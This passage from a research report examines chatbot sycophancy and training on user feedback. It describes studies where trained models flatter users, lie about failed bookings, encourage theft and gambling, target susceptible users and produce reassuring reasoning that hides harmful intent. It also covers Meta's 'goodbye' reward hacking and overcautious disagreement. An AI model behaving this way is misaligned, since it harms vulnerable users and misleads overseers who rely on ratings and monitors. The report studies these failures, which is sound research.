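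Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a controlled test of a setup similar to ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with invented users, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user.

Adding the matching profile immediately before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

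Past conversation had a weaker effect. A long personal chat raised the rate by about 2 points, even when it came from a different invented user, while an equally long conversation about unrelated math, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. A matched profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

The experiment is better evidence for a general memory effect than anything OpenAI has released. But the users were synthetic, the messages were meant to provoke agreement, and the memory stored about a real user may be sparse or out of date. If ChatGPT's memory works in a similar way, it could have made a flattering model worse for people with long chat histories, but it would not explain the absurd praise for joke business plans from users ChatGPT had no memory of.

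### Thumbs ratings from a working chatbot

OpenAI has not released its thumbs data, but Anthropic has published an analysis of its own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 interactions that users of the chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for disempowerment, meaning conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. Disempowerment overlaps with sycophancy, as when a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy, but it also includes cases such as a chatbot writing all of someone's messages to a romantic interest.

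Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that an automated classifier flagged as having moderate or severe potential for such harm. This was true for every kind of harm. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of even the most common kind made up fewer than one in a thousand. They would therefore have been a small part of any training data, but training on their ratings would still have rewarded the wrong behavior.

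The researchers also looked for signs in the text that harm had already happened. Where people had acted on the chatbot's suggestions and regretted it, ratings were far below average. In one typical case, a person sent a message the chatbot had drafted, then wrote back that "it wasn't me". But where people had adopted a false belief, ratings were still above average. Most expressed no regret, and some thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes.

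Users can give a thumbs-down to report harm they notice before rating, but those who are grateful for a response that supports their delusion will give it a thumbs-up. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not fix this.

These ratings come from real users, which makes them more relevant to OpenAI's reward than comparisons by paid annotators. But they show only correlations. Anthropic did not show users an alternative answer, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. A person in distress may give a thumbs-up because the chatbot was patient with her, and might have given one even if it had gently disagreed.

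In a further test, the team had an Anthropic reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, choose among up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Giving it more responses to choose from did not much change how often it picked such answers. Anthropic's full training signal was evidently less biased than users' raw thumbs ratings, but it did not reduce the problem either.

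### Experiments on volunteers

Only a randomized experiment can establish that flattery itself raises a rating. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each person read one reply, which sided with either the poster or the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live, eight-round conversation with a chatbot. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either affirm or disapprove of the participant's actions.

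Participants who got the affirming version became more convinced that they were in the right. The difference was about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1 point in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the live one. When the researchers asked participants to write a letter to the other person in the dispute, half of the affirming group apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

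They nonetheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted their source more. In the live experiment, they also rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions 13% higher. This matches what OpenAI employees remembered about HH's A/B test, although what people say they will do at the end of a paid survey is weaker evidence than actual return visits.

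The experiment comes closer to the conditions in which users give a thumbs-up than most preference datasets do. Each participant rated one version without seeing the other, and in the live conversations, participants were judging replies about their own lives.

The study's weakness is its choice of chatbots to compare. An earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the instructions for the live chatbots, which were versions of GPT-4o. One was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong. Some may have rated the disapproving chatbot lower because it condemned them unfairly.

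Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Their experiments therefore show that people prefer affirmation to disapproval. But OpenAI was choosing between a lot of affirmation (HH) and somewhat less (the March version), so the difference in ratings was probably smaller.

Participants often described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In the preprint, people who had talked to the disapproving chatbot described it that way about as often. If people mistake flattery for an impartial opinion, asking them whether a chatbot was honest won't reveal that it flattered them.

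### When flattery costs the user something

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task with measurable results, unlike a quarrel, where it is hard to say what a good answer would have been. The researchers asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used one chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and another that corrected them. The two chatbots behaved much the same when a student had made no mistake.

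Students did significantly worse with the endorsing chatbot and corrected fewer of their wrong ideas. By the researchers' count, students relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of interactions with that chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

With only 24 participants, a modest difference in ratings could have gone undetected. The correcting chatbot also had the unusual advantage of a second model that had access to the solutions and identified which of the student's beliefs were wrong. Still, although these students did not prefer flattery as the people in the *Science* experiments did, they did not rate the flattering chatbot clearly lower either, even though it had hurt their results and they could see those results on the screen.

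If users rate accurate and flattering answers to technical questions equally, those ratings do nothing to offset a preference for flattery in other conversations. That would be enough to cause trouble for a company training on thumbs-up feedback.

Ratings might improve if people gave them later. *RLHS* (2025) compared immediate judgments with judgments made in hindsight. The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model as shopping assistants, one on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that accounted for a simulated outcome. Volunteers talked to an assistant, decided whether to buy something and rated their satisfaction. Then they learned more about how the purchase had turned out and rated their satisfaction again.

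The assistant trained on immediate feedback scored slightly higher on the first rating, averaging 3.74. Satisfaction with it dropped significantly once people had the extra information, and the assistant trained with hindsight scored much higher on the second rating, at 3.71. An A/B test that used only the first rating would have favored the worse assistant.

Shopping is an easy case for this method because a buyer soon finds out whether the product has the promised features. But the Claude data suggest that a user who leaves a partner or stops a medication because a chatbot encouraged it may never see that decision as a mistake.

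## Experiments that trained models on user feedback

Two teams have tested how training on user feedback changes a model, which studies of ratings alone don't show. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly to earn heart reactions from users, then tested the results on the public. Their experiment is the closest published parallel to what OpenAI described. Before the April update, a mostly academic team trained small models on thumbs-style ratings from simulated users, and those models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage gambling.

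### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they looked at whether new users of Meta's chatbot were still active in the second week, adjusting for how heavily people had used it on the first day. Users who hearted a share of replies 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in the share of replies given a thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share given a thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

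So hearts predict whether users will return slightly better than thumbs do. But people who already like a chatbot will probably both heart its replies and come back, so the correlation doesn't show that a model which receives more hearts will keep more users. Even if the link were entirely causal, the effect would be tiny. Meta's most successful model raised the share of hearted messages by 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of a user staying by about 0.02%.

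The team's reward model for predicting hearts used up to ten turns of conversation. Given one hearted reply and one without a heart, it scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live use.

The reward model had two faults that matter for sycophancy. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes scored appropriate refusals too low because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward.

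### Three models and a live test

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). OpenAI has not published an ablation of this kind. Each trained model answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
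| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The smaller increase is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%). Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the larger drop means annotators would prefer the answer from the model without the heart reward about 56% of the time. A user probably wouldn't notice a difference that small in one conversation.

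The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The length of replies hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

Some of that increase may have come from a change in what users wrote. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users adjust their prompts to a model's earlier replies, so a model can raise its score by encouraging prompts on which it does well. A more affectionate chatbot may attract more affectionate conversations, which tend to earn hearts. Han and colleagues did not separate this effect from users liking the chatbot's replies to the same prompts more.

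### Goodbyes and flattery

The goodbyes were reward hacking. People often heart the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The model with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, the model answered each message with another goodbye. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

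The goodbyes probably account for few of the extra hearts. The model with the highest weight said "bye" in about 20,800 more messages per million. If users hearted those messages at twice the usual rate, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone.

Repeated goodbyes are a different kind of reward hacking from flattery and are easier to detect. They are an obvious malfunction, and a developer can find them by counting a word. Flattery has no single identifying word and often looks like good service to the person receiving it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method of reading samples and running a sentiment classifier did not scale and could miss subtler changes in behavior.

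The experiments did not measure sycophancy. They tested helpfulness, safety violations, unnecessary refusals and hearts, none of which directly shows whether the models endorsed more false beliefs or bad plans. In one reply that the heart model scored highly, the chatbot tells a user that "thug life" is only part of their story and urges them to choose a different path, which suggests that hearts can reward kind disagreement.

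Still, a warmer tone can reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models specifically for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. Meta's models may also have become less accurate, but they became warmer in a different way and perhaps to a different degree.

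### The warning from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model would learn if some users rewarded harmful replies. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios.

Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. From each batch of 160 conversations, the researchers took the ten highest rated as thumbs-up examples and the ten lowest rated as thumbs-down examples. They trained the chatbot to give replies more like the first group and less like the second. Then they collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

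They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening prompts in total:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit or urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
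| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, said she was "not stealing", and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

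### Finding the susceptible users

In those experiments every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users now rated sound advice highly, while a minority still wanted encouragement. The chatbot also received background notes about each user, much like ChatGPT's memory. The notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

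Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This gets higher ratings than treating everyone alike, because each group receives the replies it prefers. Good ratings from the majority therefore don't stop the model from learning to harm the minority, as long as it can tell the two groups apart.

In follow-up tests, half the users were susceptible but were no longer described as gullible in the notes. The chatbot still learned to target them when the only clue was that they liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. In that test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

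Harm of this kind is hard to find with ordinary tests. If 2% of users are susceptible and a model misbehaves with all of them and nobody else, its average rate of harm is only 2%. On a benchmark that includes no such users, the rate may be zero. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two sycophancy tests from Anthropic's 2023 study and on a test for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

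The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Someone checking it for signs of bad intent could easily have found it reassuring.

### Safeguards that helped only partly

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

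The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. When the chatbot helped with bookings, filtering stopped it from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The filter often missed this, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it was deceptive.

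Training favors responses that the filter misses, as it does with an imperfect detector of agreement. Obvious lies are the easiest to filter out, and users would probably have discovered those eventually anyway.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

One objection is that the researchers built the problem into the experiment by deciding what the simulated users would like, which the chatbot then learned to provide. Real people may reward encouragement to steal much less often than the simulated users did. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that reliably lead to good experiences.

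The researchers reply that the result doesn't depend on most users behaving this way. If a small minority reward harmful replies, a model can learn to identify those users during training. They add that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite a study with human raters by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught models to mislead the people judging them. As for model size, they saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

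The reply answers the claim that this couldn't happen outside a simulation. Anthropic's analysis of real thumbs ratings supports the reply, since users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices. But the reply doesn't establish how often training on real ratings would produce such behavior. In the basic experiments, the chatbot also trained only on simulated users' approval. OpenAI and Meta combined users' approval with other rewards, which should make extreme behavior less likely.

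Later work suggests that the outcome also depends on the training method and the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings adapted from the earlier study. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and they measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the rest.

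Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference between the therapy and advice settings to cues in the prompt. Larger models responded more cautiously when the prompt said that they were acting as therapists and that the user was vulnerable. They were also better at detecting a wish for approval in a user's writing style and exploiting it. In one example, a trained chatbot replied "Go for it!" to an aspiring fashion model who asked whether to start smoking to stay thin.

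ChatGPT is closer to the advice setting, because it is a general assistant that often has to infer what users want from how they write. The result therefore gives little reason to think GPT-4o's size protected it, though none of the tested models was close to a frontier model.

Safety training offered some protection. Two base models without it exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five replies to a prompt and compared them, so a model that almost never wrote a harmful reply had little chance to learn from one. The earlier study picked the best-rated conversations from a much larger batch, where a single harmful reply could stand out. A company that collects ratings from hundreds of millions of users also has a very large batch to pick from.

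Models' scores on one standard sycophancy test before training predicted which of them would later exploit users in the advice setting. The scores did not reliably predict this in the other two settings, and most of the other safety benchmarks predicted little in any of the three.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20,000 conversations with ordinary and biased users and trained models on the results. When biased users made up only 10% of the population, the models became less honest on separate tests, which check whether a model under pressure contradicts what it would otherwise say is true. This suggests that the damage from bad feedback can spread beyond the conversations used in training. A benchmark can sometimes detect that damage, if it measures the behavior that changed.

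### Attempts at repair

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to correct for two problems when turning user feedback into a reward. A missing reaction does not mean the user disliked the response, and some responses are more likely than others to get any reaction. The method produced more accurate reward models in the researchers' tests. It should help with problems like Meta's goodbyes, which earned hearts partly because of where they came in a conversation. It would not remove a real preference for flattery, because a more accurate model of what users like would include that preference.

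Other teams train models on users' follow-up messages instead of button ratings. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used these messages together with users' long-term histories, and reported better personalization and instruction following. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), training on the content of users' feedback improved answers to short test questions but not to longer and more complex ones. Follow-up messages carry more information than a thumbs-up, but they can still be misleading, as when a user thanks the model for bad advice.

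Feedback is easier to trust when it comes from an outcome rather than the user's impression of a response. The software company Cursor trains its coding model on how people use it. *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that after this training, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Users are likely to remove code that doesn't work, however appealingly the model presents it, but there is no equivalent test for advice about a marriage. Even for code, Cursor calls reward hacking "especially acute" in this kind of training.

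As a remedy, OpenAI proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. The best test of a similar idea comes from Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 signals from users, such as whether they would gain an insight, complain, or return within days. In conversations with simulated users, they then used different combinations of these predictions to choose among four candidate replies at each turn.

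Choosing replies only by how likely the user was predicted to return raised simulated retention by just 0.78 percentage points, because a single reply rarely makes much difference to whether someone comes back. Choosing replies that would make the user agree with the chatbot, which the researchers regard as sycophancy, raised it by 1.47 points. But it also led the simulated users to write shorter messages and show fewer signs of distress, apparently because they were confiding less. Choosing replies by a balanced mixture of 26 signals raised retention by 1.54 points without those side effects.

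The agreement-seeking chatbot retained users almost as well as the balanced one, so a company that looked only at whether people came back would have had little reason to reject it. The differences showed up in other measurements, which somebody had to think of in advance.

Slingshot then trained a model on the balanced mixture and tested it for three weeks, with about 6,700 real users in each group. The share of users returning after a day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share returning after a week rose by 2.60. Users expressed more insight and positive feeling, but they also agreed with the chatbot more often. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can't distinguish sycophancy from a good therapeutic relationship. They didn't measure symptoms, so the trial doesn't show whether users got better.

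A simpler precaution is to limit how the feedback is used. *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper by another team at Meta, concluded that models trained to predict thumbs-up were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and cited ChatGPT's sycophancy as an example of the danger. The team used these models' scores only alongside other scores, to rank example responses before fine-tuning.

The team had also learned to distrust very high scores. One version of its chatbot beat the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons when scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7% when scored by one trained on internal conversations. In the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This rule would also apply to thumbs ratings, though they may have had nothing to do with this failure.

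Correcting the reward may not stop a chatbot from flattering users if its training conversations already contain flattery. The same team tried to stop its chatbot from overusing emojis by hiding them from the reward model. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages.

### Comparison with the GPT-4o account

Meta's experiment supports several parts of OpenAI's explanation. Adding users' approval to the mixture of rewards lowered helpfulness even though the weight on helpfulness stayed the same, much as OpenAI believed its new signal had weakened the primary one. The effect grew as the weight on approval increased. The model with the clearest reward hacking also got the most hearts in the live test, so a company that chose by hearts alone would have released it. HH's popularity with users similarly helped it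 win.

The experiment is also relevant to Yang and colleagues' objection that blaming preference data for sycophancy puts the fault on users instead of developers. Both of Meta's heart-trained runs used the same reward model, trained on users' heart reactions. The weight engineers gave that model determined whether the chatbot's tone changed modestly or it said goodbye over and over.

The simulated experiments resemble the April replies more closely in content. Their topics included stopping medication, disordered eating and impulsive decisions, and the trained chatbots praised bad choices in similar language. They also showed in 2024 that standard tests could miss such changes in behavior. But the April update's flattery was widespread and easy to see, while the most worrying models in the simulations behaved well with nearly everyone. Nothing in the public record shows that GPT-4o singled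 out susceptible users, though screenshots and average scores would be poor ways to detect it.

Hearts also express affection more clearly than thumbs do. Meta's reward used no negative reactions, while OpenAI's included thumbs-down. Meta changed one weight at a time, but OpenAI changed several things at once.

Neither experiment can establish how much of the April update's sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. Nor do they settle whether real users' approval makes a model more sycophantic when it is one modest reward among several. Han and colleagues used feedback from real users but didn't measure sycophancy. Williams and colleagues measured it, but with simulated users and no competing rewards. Meta could help answer the more general question by running a sycophancy test on its three existing models.

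## Measured sycophancy in ChatGPT and other assistants since the rollback

OpenAI has tested its later models for sycophancy and published some of the scores. In these tests, sycophancy fell sharply from GPT-4o to its successor, GPT-5, released in August 2025. It is much less clear how much the rollback itself reduced sycophancy.

### The restored model

The rollback removed whatever sycophancy the April update had added, but not any already in the March version, which Altman had also criticized. OpenAI published no scores for either version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

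Nine days after the rollback, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, but wondered what they would have shown. He also worried that preventing misbehavior might be far harder than anyone could currently manage. He then tested ChatGPT himself and, in a subtitle listed in the *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, called the results "extremely weird" and warned that making AI behave is a long way off. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so outsiders could test only its replacement.

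Three months after the rollback, OpenAI published a sycophancy score for GPT-4o as a baseline for GPT-5. It described the baseline as the most recent GPT-4o, which may not have been the March version. The score therefore can't be used to judge the rollback, but it shows that GPT-4o was still quite sycophantic.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 against it

The GPT-5 family includes gpt-5-main, a fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, a slower model that reasons at length before it answers. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on these models, notes that a system prompt is easy to edit but affects a model's output less than further training does. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. It scored how sycophantic the model's responses were in conversations resembling real ones, and used the scores as a reward signal.

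This is close to the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues worked out, except that OpenAI scored the degree of sycophancy and not just its presence. Such a penalty can work even if users' approval remains part of the reward. In the earlier example with two signals, the flattering answer about the business plan scored 0.02 higher than the correcting answer when the user signal made up 40% of the reward. Subtracting 0.05 from flattering answers would have made the correcting answer score higher.

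OpenAI did not say in its account of this training whether thumbs ratings were still among the rewards. It did keep using users' preferences to train GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers each message, along with data on when users switched models and measured correctness.

### What the GPT-5 figures measure

OpenAI measured the results offline and in live use. The offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. Lower scores are better:

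| Model | Sycophancy score | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (most recent version) | 0.145 | |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | 64% lower |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | 72% lower |

One sentence in the card assigns the first two scores to the wrong models, but the card's table has them right. The card's section on sycophancy doesn't define the scale. If the score is the share of sycophantic responses, GPT-4o was sycophantic in about one response in seven and gpt-5-main in about one in nineteen. The scores don't measure how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use, because OpenAI picked messages that might cause trouble.

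For the live measurement, OpenAI randomly sampled responses during early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI called these results preliminary and gave no absolute rates. If one GPT-4o response in 100 was sycophantic, a 69% fall would leave about one in 320. If it was one in ten, the same fall would leave about one in 32, which would still mean many sycophantic responses across hundreds of millions of users.

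Sycophancy fell about as much on a random sample of real traffic as on the difficult messages, so the training seems to have done more than teach the model to handle one set of prompts.

More seriously, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score and then reported sycophancy scores without saying whether the same grader produced both. If it did, training didn't penalize any flattery that the grader misses, and the reported scores leave it out too.

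The imperfect detector from the theory section, which caught four in five agreeing responses, shows how misleading this could be. With a penalty of 1.5 instead of 1, training would cut the share of responses flagged from 16% to 5%, about as steep a fall as OpenAI reported, but the true rate of agreement would rise from 20% to 31%.

Nothing suggests that this happened to GPT-5, and a good grader may miss far fewer than one in five sycophantic responses. It would help to have people judge a sample of responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. OpenAI did something similar for its test of factual errors, where people agreed with the grader 75% of the time, but it reported no such check for sycophancy.

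Graders could also mistake a change of tone for a change of substance. Adler had warned in Fortune (2025) that a model might learn to avoid only obvious flattery. In the *Science* experiments, affirming chatbots made people surer that they were in the right. According to Fortune (2026), co-author Cinoo Lee told reporters that making the tone more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference. This suggests that a chatbot that stops flattering users but still recommends a bad plan may do about as much harm as before.

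### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card about sensitive conversations. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT better recognize and respond to distress, and it reported that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80%. It also added tests for emotional reliance. Sycophancy can do great damage in such conversations, but the drop doesn't measure sycophancy specifically, because responses can fall short for other reasons, such as failing to notice distress.

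A later set of tests covers the Model Spec as a whole. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations, with help from AI models, to test responses against 225 of its clauses. An automated grader scored each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passed if its median score was at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, the fast version of GPT-5 82%, and two later GPT-5 models 84% and 87%.

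These results are consistent with a real improvement after GPT-4o, but they provide little evidence about sycophancy in particular, because most clauses concern something else and each has fewer than three test conversations on average. Guo and Wolfe expected some of the increase anyway, because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. They also caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, received the highest score, 89%.

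OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes seven points about the model's safety, on subjects such as cyberattacks, jailbreaks and agents that exceed their authority, but none is about sycophancy. Later in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of emotional reliance among users under 18.

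OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change. Comparing scores across cards would therefore not show whether GPT-5's improvement has lasted.

### Personal guidance from Claude

Anthropic has studied requests for personal advice, where sycophancy is hardest to test. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the company's researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people wanted advice about their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

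An automated classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It flagged sycophantic behavior in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude's common failures included agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side and helping people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

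Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. The sycophancy rate across the other topics averages about 7%. The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret, because a chatbot that goes along with someone's faith may just be respectful, and an automated classifier can't always distinguish that from sycophancy.

Anthropic thinks pushback partly explains the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Users disputed what Claude told them in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. The rate of sycophancy was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

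But these figures explain very little of the gap. Six more conversations in every hundred involve pushback, and the sycophancy rate is 9 points higher in conversations with pushback, so the extra pushback adds only about half a percentage point. Claude may give way more easily to pushback about relationships than about other subjects, or the one-sided stories may matter more than the pushback.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The model being trained gave two responses to each situation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave. Users' approval was not a direct part of this reward, but Anthropic tested for sycophancy using real conversations that people had shared by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down and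 in which earlier models had been sycophantic.

The researchers gave the two new models part of each conversation and presented the earlier replies as the models' own. This makes the test harder, because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and both new models also improved on other subjects.

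Part of that improvement could come from how the researchers chose the conversations. Some of the earlier models' failures were probably due to chance, so testing on conversations where those models failed puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic also acknowledges that many things change between model generations and that it cannot say how much the new training data contributed.

In one of the test conversations, a user who wanted praise for their writing asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user excessively, while Mythos Preview said it had too little information to judge. Josh Whiton had asked GPT-4o a similar question in April 2025, and it estimated an IQ of at least 130. A leading assistant was therefore still failing this kind of test about a year later.

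### Needless disagreement

A model can also become too contrary. The GPT-5 scores count only sycophancy, so a model that contradicted every user would score perfectly. Anthropic's classifier has a similar weakness, since it gives models credit for holding a position under challenge, even though the user may be right.

In an invented example, 100 users each make a claim, and 80 of them are right. A model endorses 4 of the 20 false claims and disputes 2 of the 80 true ones, for a total of 6 mistakes. After training against sycophancy, it endorses only 1 false claim but disputes 8 true ones. Its sycophancy has fallen by three-quarters, but its total mistakes have risen from 6 to 9. A developer who measured only how often the model endorsed false claims would report a success.

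OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 but no rate of needless disagreement, so the scores don't show whether it overcorrected. It does measure a related fault, and says GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". That result concerns sensitive requests, not disputes over facts or plans, but it shows that a company can test for excessive caution and excessive compliance together.

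The best replies may avoid both faults. In another of Anthropic's test conversations, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 explained that the messages themselves weren't clingy, but that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That reply would be hard to score on a test that only counts agreement and disagreement.

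### Why the figures cannot be ranked

It is tempting to put the published figures in order and conclude that one assistant flatters less than another. They measure different things:

| Test | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offline test of GPT-4o | Level of sycophancy on messages that could provoke it | 0.145 |
| Anthropic's guidance study | Real requests for guidance that include sycophantic behavior | 9% |
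| Chatbots judging Reddit disputes | Siding with people whose behavior readers judged inappropriate | 42% |
| OLMo 3, tested by Blank and colleagues | Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 32% |
| OLMo 3, tested by Yang and colleagues | Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 63.8% |

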